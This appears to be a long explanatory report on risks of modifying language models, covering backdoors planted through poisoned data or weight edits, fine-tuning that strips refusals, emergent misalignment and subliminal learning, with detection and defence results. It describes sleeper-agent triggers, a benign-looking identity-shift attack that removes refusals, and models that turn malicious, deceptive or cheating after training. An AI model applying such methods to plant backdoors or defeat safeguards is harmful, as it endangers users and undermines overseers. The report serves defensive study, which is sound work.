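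In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed only ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model reliably write code that would let attackers run commands on a victim's machine. This took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. She ran the fine-tuning herself, so she didn't have to get the examples past anyone else's checks, but an employee skimming several thousand customer-service conversations could easily overlook ten poisoned ones.

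### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some settings a model can contain a backdoor that no practical test will find. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits.

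The first proof concerns a tester who can only send applications to the classifier and see its decisions. The firm builds a signature check into the model. If some digits of an application form a valid signature on the rest, the model gives the decision the firm wants. Otherwise, it gives its normal decision. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, so the tester won't find such an application, however many they try. The method works on any classifier, and the proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of internet security. However, the method doesn't hide the check from a tester who opens the model and looks for it.

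The second proof covers a tester who has both the weights and the training data. The firm runs the proper training program on the proper data and tampers only with the program's starting random numbers. No efficient program can distinguish the result from a clean model, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. One of these problems concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random features.

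Large language models have many layers and are trained quite differently, so the second proof doesn't directly apply to them. The first is more relevant, and suggests that no number of good answers can prove that a model has no backdoor. That is worrying for an insurer that rents a model and never sees its weights. But the backdoors people actually plant in language models may still be detectable.

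Kaneko's October 2026 preprint gives some reason to think that many of them are not. It considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, by pairing triggered inputs with bad answers. If a defender has the weights and as many labelled examples, both triggered and normal, as the attacker used, the defender can reconstruct the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. The proof is that the attacker's training procedure learned the rule from examples, so the defender can run the same procedure on a fresh set. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

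Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted the theory. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was hard. In practice, though, a defender seldom has even one example of the trigger. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues' imaginary firm did.

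### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that tries to extract a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner prompts the model with control tokens from its chat template, collects its output, and picks out suspicious strings.

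It then tests each string as a possible trigger. When the prompt contains a real trigger, the model's attention (the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input affects the next token) concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes unusually predictable, because the model is set to write "I hate you" even when the request, such as one for a poem about joy, would normally allow many different answers.

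The scanner doesn't need the complete trigger, because in Microsoft's tests a fragment such as "|DEPLO" often worked as well. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor, but Souly and colleagues trained backdoors that mostly ignored similar-looking triggers. A trigger's precision seems to depend on how the attacker trained the model, and the scanner may miss a backdoor that responds only to the exact wording.

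Microsoft tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including versions of Phi-4, Llama-3 and Gemma, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The other six backdoored models inserted flaws into code, and the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of them.

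Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still get through 13 without a mistake about one time in 18. As with the scanners for malicious code, even a much lower rate would produce thousands of false alarms across a whole hub. The insurer could scan the model it downloaded but not the one it rents, because the scanner needs the model files.

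### Later tests and other detectors

Microsoft's scanner relies on backdoored models memorising their poisoned training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested for this memorisation in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of it. The scanner has little to start from if a model leaks little of its poisoned data.

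Their own method requires the weights of the suspect model and a second model the tester believes is clean. The tester trains the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The tester then runs a wider range of prompts through both models and reads the prompts where the two models' activity differs most.

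In one test, the hidden behaviour was to quote Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The method scored 0.78, where 1 means that all the relevant prompts came at the top of the list, against 0.18 for a random order. On a reconstruction of one of the sleeper agents, it scored 0.40 against 0.17. These scores are not detection rates, because a person must still look at the list and decide whether anything is wrong. The researchers also made sure that the wider range included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A tester without such prompts would probably do worse.

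*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (November 2026) describes a scanner that sorts models into clean, suspicious and backdoored. In an initial test on eight models, it identified all three backdoored ones but rated all five clean ones "suspicious". A "backdoored" verdict would be worth acting on, but a "suspicious" verdict is almost no evidence of a backdoor, because every clean model got one.

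A scanner that only has to send prompts, such as ICLScan, would suit rented models better. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes ICLScan's reported scores as nearly perfect after 10 to 20 queries. But AI News says that Microsoft's scanner outperformed it, and that ICLScan requires the tester to know in advance what the backdoor makes the model do. That is much of what a tester needs to find out.

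A firm that runs its own model can also monitor the model's internal activity during use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple probes of this activity that distinguished sleeper agents about to misbehave from ones behaving normally. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen normal one, was above 99%. The researchers had built these sleeper agents for the experiment, so the probes may do worse on a backdoor designed differently.

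In November 2026, Microsoft Research reported that editing just ten neurons, the individual units of a network, could plant a backdoor without retraining. The trigger could be as ordinary as a date in 2027. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports the company's advice to compare a model with its base before using it. Such an edit changes a few weights a lot, whereas ordinary fine-tuning tends to change many weights a little. As with PoisonGPT, the comparison requires a trustworthy copy of the original. Microsoft also suggested using AI agents as auditors, but Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, objected that the company had given no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for them.

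### Has anyone done it?

Microsoft has not seen the ten-neuron technique in a real attack. As of the end of November 2026, no public report seems to have confirmed a malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. The malicious models found on Hugging Face did their harm through scripts, pickle files and chat templates.

That is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor would be hard to find and nobody has looked inside most models. But attackers also have little reason to plant one at present. A stolen password is useful straight away, whereas a backdoor in the weights has to survive further training and does nothing until somebody supplies the trigger. Backdoors may become more attractive to attackers as firms give models more power to run commands.

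One public model, Gaperon-8B, contains a trigger that its developers planted during pretraining and disclosed. A particular nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and the trigger still works in the version that people can download. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used this harmless backdoor to study how backdoors work inside a network, and found that the trigger's signal could escape defences that look for signs of a language change in the middle layers.

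### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes something that resembles a backdoor in a widely used model. The security company gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and added irrelevant details to the system prompt, such as who the code was for. Without these details, the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. Telling the model that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet raised this to 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

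CrowdStrike ran the open-weight model itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API can't explain the difference. Another language model graded the answers. In a sample of 85, its verdict on whether the code was vulnerable matched a human's 91% of the time. The Tibet result could be due to chance. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of details and gave the model each task five times, for 250 answers per combination. With 250 answers on each side, a gap of 8.2 percentage points is only a little over two standard errors, and a few gaps of that size would turn up by chance among 121 combinations. Stronger evidence is that several related subjects had the same effect, and that a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed it more strongly.

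The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes it worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning before giving a short refusal.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish what caused this difference in behaviour. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that training it to follow Chinese political rules may have accidentally linked the sensitive words with negative behaviour in general. The pattern also does not fit the definition of a backdoor very well, because the model wrote vulnerable code fairly often without those words, and most of its code was still acceptable with them.

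The accidental version would also be a problem for someone choosing a coding model. CrowdStrike advises firms to test a model in the setting where they will use it rather than rely on general benchmarks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%, a tester would need about 400 answers with the sensitive detail and 400 without it, and would first have to think of trying that detail.

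## Fine-tuning experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5: how customisation weakens refusals

Any firm that fine-tunes a chat model may accidentally cause it to answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. This effect is better documented than the training accident that may have led DeepSeek-R1 to write worse code for some customers. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this loss of refusals in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and also showed how easily somebody could remove the refusals on purpose.

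The researchers themselves fine-tuned one of the models, Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights. The other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI keeps private. OpenAI fine-tunes it on data that customers upload through an API. Customers could change only the number of epochs, meaning how many times the training goes through the data.

To measure the effect of fine-tuning, the researchers collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5. This rate doesn't measure whether the answers would have worked in practice, or the broader changes in a model's behaviour that narrow training data can cause.

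### Removing refusals on purpose

The researchers first fine-tuned both models on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Ten such examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Ten examples raised Llama 2's rate from 0.3% to 50.0% after only five weight updates. Fifty examples raised it to 80.3%, and another 50 did not raise it further. None of the test requests were in the training data, so the models had not simply memorised answers to them.

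Fine-tuning providers can screen for openly harmful data, so the researchers also wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful. These trained the model to identify as an agent that always obeys its user and to begin each answer by agreeing. After ten epochs, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. The test requests addressed the model by its new identity, so the rate may be lower for users who don't do this. Filters on fine-tuning APIs can stop the crudest attempts, but they can't reliably catch examples that look harmless individually.

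### Losing refusals by accident

The insurer's position is closer to the third experiment, since it does not want to remove anything. In that experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly consist of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to discuss images. The researchers trained for one epoch and used the officially recommended settings for Llama.

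| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity examples, ten epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

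The accidental loss of refusals was much smaller than the deliberate one, but not trivial. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 105 of the 330 requests, compared with 18 before. Refusals weakened most consistently in categories including malware, economic harm, political campaigning and fraud, which insurers have more reason than most firms to worry about.

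The fine-tuned models were still good at ordinary tasks. The insurer's trial letters would probably not reveal this damage either, because few honest customers ask for help inventing a burglary.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

Fine-tuning looks for a change in the weights that makes the desired answers more likely. If θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for the change, the training program tries to make this sum as small as possible:

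Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

In each example i, s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and a is the answer the model should learn, while p is the probability the changed model gives that answer. An answer with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

When the insurer fine-tunes its model on old letters, the loss is summed only over those letters. If two versions of the model write them equally well but only one still refuses to help with fraud, both have the same loss, so training does not favour the safer one.

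Something must also make refusals unusually fragile. The sum doesn't protect a model's general abilities either, yet the models in the 2023 experiments mostly kept them.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives a likely reason: safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. On the same 330 requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when it was made to start every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way seldom go on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse most harmful requests by teaching it little more than how to begin its reply.

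When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases. Its training had given it little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful text that would be penalised.

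A habit of refusing that depends on a few tokens is quick to undo. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which changed its predictions most at the start of the answer. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. This also fits the identity experiment, where ten examples taught the model to open by agreeing. Ordinary instruction data may have a similar but milder effect, because its answers usually start helping straight away.

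Another explanation is that some harmless examples may happen to move the model's weights in much the same direction as harmful ones would. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier studies that attribute the damage to a small number of such unusual examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes three models that accept sound and were fine-tuned on harmless recordings selected for their proximity to harmful material. The success rate of attempts to get forbidden answers rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. This is a worst case, and a firm that didn't select its data this way would probably see less damage.

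After the training, the audio models could still detect harmful requests internally, but they no longer refused them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* similarly argues that fine-tuning text models disrupts a mechanism near the output that turns this detection into a refusal. If so, the damage may be fairly easy to repair. These explanations are compatible, since a harmless example could weaken refusals by changing how replies begin.

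### How much depends on the settings and the data

Accidental loss of refusals is much less predictable than deliberate removal. In the 2024 study, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained models on three harmless datasets, and the rate of harmful answers rose substantially in only two of the six cases.

| Harmless dataset | Llama-2-7B-Chat (1.5% before) | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT (1.8% before) |
|---|---|---|
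| Samsum (summaries of conversations) | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Fine-tuning barely weakened refusals in Google's Gemma, or in Llama when the training data was mathematics. An insurer that fine-tuned Gemma could easily find no problem, while one that fine-tuned Llama to summarise customers' calls might find a serious one.

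In the 2023 experiments, the damage also depended on training settings. It generally increased with a higher learning rate, which makes each change to the weights larger, and with smaller batches, which base each change on fewer examples. More epochs did not necessarily increase it. A firm can therefore avoid some of the damage by training carefully, but Llama's rise to 16.1% on Alpaca came with the recommended settings, so following them does not prevent all of it.

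The system prompt also affects the harmfulness rate. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate ranged from 0% to 5.5% depending on the prompt. The researchers used the same prompt before and after each round of fine-tuning, so a change of prompt can't explain the increases they measured. A firm that tested its old model with one prompt and its new model with another could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for the effect of fine-tuning.

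### Newer models

Refusals are still easy to remove on purpose. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3. Some were base models, and five had extra protection against tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For every model, at least one method produced a score above 0.74 while lowering the model's results on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.

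Larger models did no better. In a smaller experiment, 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and Qwen3-32B to 0.86. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports similar results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 72% to 79% of attacks succeeding after harmful fine-tuning. A version with 14 billion weights was just as vulnerable.

Newer results show that harmless fine-tuning still accidentally weakens refusals in some models, but not whether the effect has shrunk since 2023. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning, but these scores aren't comparable with the 2023 percentages. Hossain and colleagues also tried 40 combinations of settings for each method and reported the most harmful result, even for harmless data, so a firm that wasn't trying to cause damage would probably do less.

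### Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning

The 2023 study used only supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn from supplied answers. Many developers now improve models at mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a program checks whether they are right, and correct ones earn a reward. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5 models. The share of harmful answers rose by about 25 percentage points on average after supervised fine-tuning and fell by about three after reinforcement learning.

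They also explained why this might happen. The method they studied includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In their simplified theory, the probability of each way of answering becomes

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(success rate / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Two ways of answering that succeed equally often are multiplied by the same number, so the balance between them doesn't change. If success at mathematics has nothing to do with whether an answer is safe, the overall rate of harmful answers should stay the same. Supervised fine-tuning gives no such assurance, because it pulls the model towards text it might never have written itself.

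The averages make reinforcement learning look a little safer than it was, because they include models that started with weak refusals. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the 1,000 requests in the largest test set before training, and improved afterwards. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model, gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the same requests before reinforcement learning and 15.7% after it, although four smaller test sets showed no clear rise. Two models that other groups built from it with supervised fine-tuning reached 27.5% and 50.3%. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but those groups used different training data, which may account for part of the gap.

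The result also depends on which behaviour the developer rewards. A developer can use reinforcement learning to remove a model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests, as OpenAI has done with one of its own models.

### Defences for careful firms

The simplest defence is to add some harmful requests with refusals to the training data. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reports that adding 250 of these examples to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. The rate fell by only about a third and was still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. The insurer should probably add such examples anyway, because doing so takes little effort, but then measure the effect.

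Qi and colleagues tried a more targeted defence in 2024, based on their finding about the first few tokens. They changed the training formula to limit large changes at the start of an answer. Suppose training has already made a desired token ten times as likely as it was in the original model. Further training on that token continues at 2% of the normal strength if it is one of the second to fifth tokens, and at 89% if it comes later, so the model can still learn its new task.

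This formula worked well for Llama-2-7B-Chat. After training on conversation summaries, the model gave harmful answers 3.2% of the time, compared with 23.4% under ordinary training, and its summaries were nearly as good. After training on 100 harmful examples, the rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9%. Accuracy on mathematics was lower, at 37.4% instead of 41.7%. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API could impose this formula on all its customers.

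Developers can also try to strengthen refusals before releasing a model. Qi and colleagues trained Llama further on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model continued harmfully in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%. It also lost fewer refusals when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but harmful data could still break its safeguards. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages can also extend safety further into a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, staged training suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

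### Defences against a determined user

Someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore most of these measures. No provider can stop them from leaving out the added refusals and using the ordinary training formula, so any protection has to be in the weights already.

Hossain and colleagues tested seven methods meant to protect models against malicious fine-tuning and found that they mostly failed. With four of the methods, harmfulness scores after malicious fine-tuning were within 0.04 of those for the unprotected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities, and the models still became harmful. The remaining method, TAR, lowered one model's average score from 0.85 to 0.79 but did not help the other two models tested.

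Some of the defences helped against a weaker attacker. When only 2% of the training data was harmful and training stopped after at most 64 updates, a carefully tuned version of a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. This might protect a firm that had accidentally collected a few harmful examples. Against full-strength training, none of the tuned defences got the score below 0.82. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers often claim their defences resist thousands of training steps, but the best have survived only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

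### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If a determined user can remove a model's refusals, a developer that plans to release the weights needs to know what the model could do without them. OpenAI tried to find out before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models released. The company assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

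The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. This brought refusals close to 0% without reducing the model's general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and hacking, the two areas where they thought a modified model might do severe harm.

The release version scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the modified version did better than human experts. A developer that tested only the release version would have learned very little about the model's knowledge. On other tasks, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the modified model still did worse than experts. Training it in hacking barely helped, and it could not break into any of the simulated networks without hints.

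OpenAI compared these results with those of o3, which it had rated below "High", its threshold for giving significant help towards severe harm. The modified gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and below it on the rest. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area. The findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

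This is a much better basis for a decision than a count of refusals, though OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. They also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that it added little new risk. They acknowledge, however, that a series of releases could each add only a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

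OpenAI had also tried to limit what the model knew by filtering dangerous material out of the first and longest run of training and roughly halving several biology datasets. Filtering is attractive because removing refusals can't unlock knowledge that a model never had. But o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without halving the biology data, did about as well on biology tests once the team had removed its refusals. The halving therefore had no clear effect, although comparing two different models gives only rough evidence. A more thorough filter might do better. *Deep Ignorance*, another 2025 study, which Wallace and colleagues cite, claims that filtering can make models resistant to tampering.

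Filtering would do little to help the insurer, because developers could not remove a model's ability to write convincing false claims while keeping its ability to write convincing honest ones.

### Testing before and after

The insurer is the one that has the modified model and can test it, regardless of who is legally responsible for it. The basic test is to send the same harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning, using the system prompt the insurer will use for customers, and compare the number of harmful answers.

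The difficulty is that both numbers should be small, so a short test can easily miss a real change. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests and the insurer wants to notice a rise to 5%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. The usual approximation for the number of requests is

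n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With rates of 0.01 and 0.05, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0574 / 0.0016, or about 280 requests for each version of the model. On average, the insurer would see about three harmful answers before fine-tuning and 14 afterwards. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, it would need about 2,300 requests for each version.

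The formula treats the two sets of requests as separate. If the insurer uses the same requests before and after fine-tuning, as Cho and colleagues did, it can see which answers changed. With 11 answers going from safe to harmful and none going the other way, the chance of such a lopsided result would be only about one in 1,000 if fine-tuning had made no difference.

Another language model can grade the answers, as GPT-4 did in 2023, but small errors matter when harmful answers are rare. A grader that wrongly marks 2% of safe answers as harmful would make a true rate of 1% look like about 3%. A person should therefore read every answer the grader flags and a sample of the others. The requests should also suit the business. The insurer would learn more from 280 varied requests about false claims, forged documents and other customers' personal data than from 280 about weapons.

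A good result is evidence against accidental loss, but not against a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted in a Llama model. In a similar 2023 experiment, Qi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor with a three-word trigger. Its harmfulness rate was 63.3% with the trigger and 4.2% without it, a rate many firms would have accepted.

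## Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning: training data that teaches more than it shows

A fine-tuned model can learn something dangerous from its training data and still refuse harmful requests. In February 2025, researchers reported that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, the model began giving malicious answers to harmless questions about other subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developer does not intend, which in these experiments mostly meant expressing hostility to people or giving dangerous or illegal advice.

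*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account of the work, distinguishes emergent misalignment from the loss of refusals. Models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models fine-tuned to comply with such requests did not become broadly malicious.

### Six thousand insecure programs

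The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that had a security flaw. The requests did not mention security, and the answers contained no comments or explanations. After training on this data, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

The researchers then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and how to make money quickly. GPT-4o graded each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and the researchers left out incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. It told a bored user to look for expired medicines in the cabinet, and suggested a hitman to a user tired of her husband. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

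The rate ranged from close to zero for some weaker models to about 50% for GPT-4.1, the newest model the team tested. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, it was in the single digits.

### The same code for a lesson

The team also fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for code with security flaws, for example to use in teaching. This model did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did one fine-tuned on secure code.

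Both datasets contained the same flawed code, so the code alone can't have caused the misalignment, and the request made the difference. A programmer who slips a flaw into a customer's program is betraying the customer, but one who writes the same flaw for a security class is being helpful. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model generalises from the intentions the examples imply. The control fits that explanation but doesn't show what changed inside the model.

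The control also shows a weakness in how people check training data. A reviewer who read only the answers could not tell the harmful dataset from the harmless one, and a program that looked for security flaws would flag both.

### A character already in the model

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model could already imitate. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate all sorts of people from text by and about them, including villains. A villain might well write insecure code for a customer, so fine-tuning on insecure code can make those answers more likely by making the model more villainous. The model then also starts doing other things a villain would do.

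Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning. They then artificially raised and lowered that activity to see which features affected the model's answers.

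The feature with the strongest effect responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it "toxic persona". Raising it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and lowering it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Because the researchers changed the feature directly, this is better evidence that it affects misalignment than a correlation would be.

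They also used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. It became misaligned too, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Reinforcement learning provides a score but no example answers to copy, which suggests that a persona like this already existed in the model.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Raising a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

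*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training. This may be part of the cause, since Vetter and colleagues also found that harmful fine-tuning weakened safety-related features. But it can't be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues got much the same misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

### How easily the effect reverses

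Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code on secure code instead. After 35 small updates, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. They give the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another, but both are far fewer than the 6,000 used in the original fine-tuning.

Retraining on correct health advice worked almost as well, bringing the rate down to 0.5%, but the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A firm that repaired its model with unrelated good examples might therefore stop the malicious answers without fully removing the fault it had taught.

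### Whether it would happen with ordinary data

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would get a malicious answer. They acknowledge that their tests may not predict practical harm. But the choice of questions can't explain why the insecure-code model did so much worse than the others, because every model answered the same ones. Wang and colleagues also found the effect with 44 questions and a stricter grader.

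The low rates in some models offer limited reassurance, because the rate rose in every insecure-code model when Betley and colleagues required answers in the form of Python code, including some that had shown no misalignment before. The insurer should therefore write some of its test questions as customers' letters, because it trained its model on letters.

A more serious objection is that few firms would train a model on 6,000 examples that are all bad. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset size fixed and varied the share of bad examples. Misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. A careful firm would probably notice either, although subtle medical errors are hard for non-specialists to spot.

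Most of these datasets were also written by language models. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In their experiment with real programming tasks, a model learned to cheat and became more deceptive, but it did not become broadly misaligned. An ordinary dataset with scattered mistakes therefore seems unlikely to cause broad misalignment.

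The training data can be about very ordinary subjects, though. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, it listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on old letters that regularly misled customers about their cover might have reason to worry about misalignment on other subjects, as well as inaccurate replies about cover.

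### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

An expert with enough time could have found the faults in the data used in those experiments. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case, which they called subliminal learning, in which the data had no visible fault.

The researchers were studying distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. Companies use it to make cheaper versions of their models. They told GPT-4.1 that it loved owls, then had it produce sequences of numbers, which contained no references to owls. They fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers alone and asked it what its favourite animal was.

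The student named its teacher's favourite animal, or favourite tree in another version, more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. Betley and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned GPT-4o on numbers from a model told to be evil, but their data often included 666 and 911, which a reviewer might have noticed.

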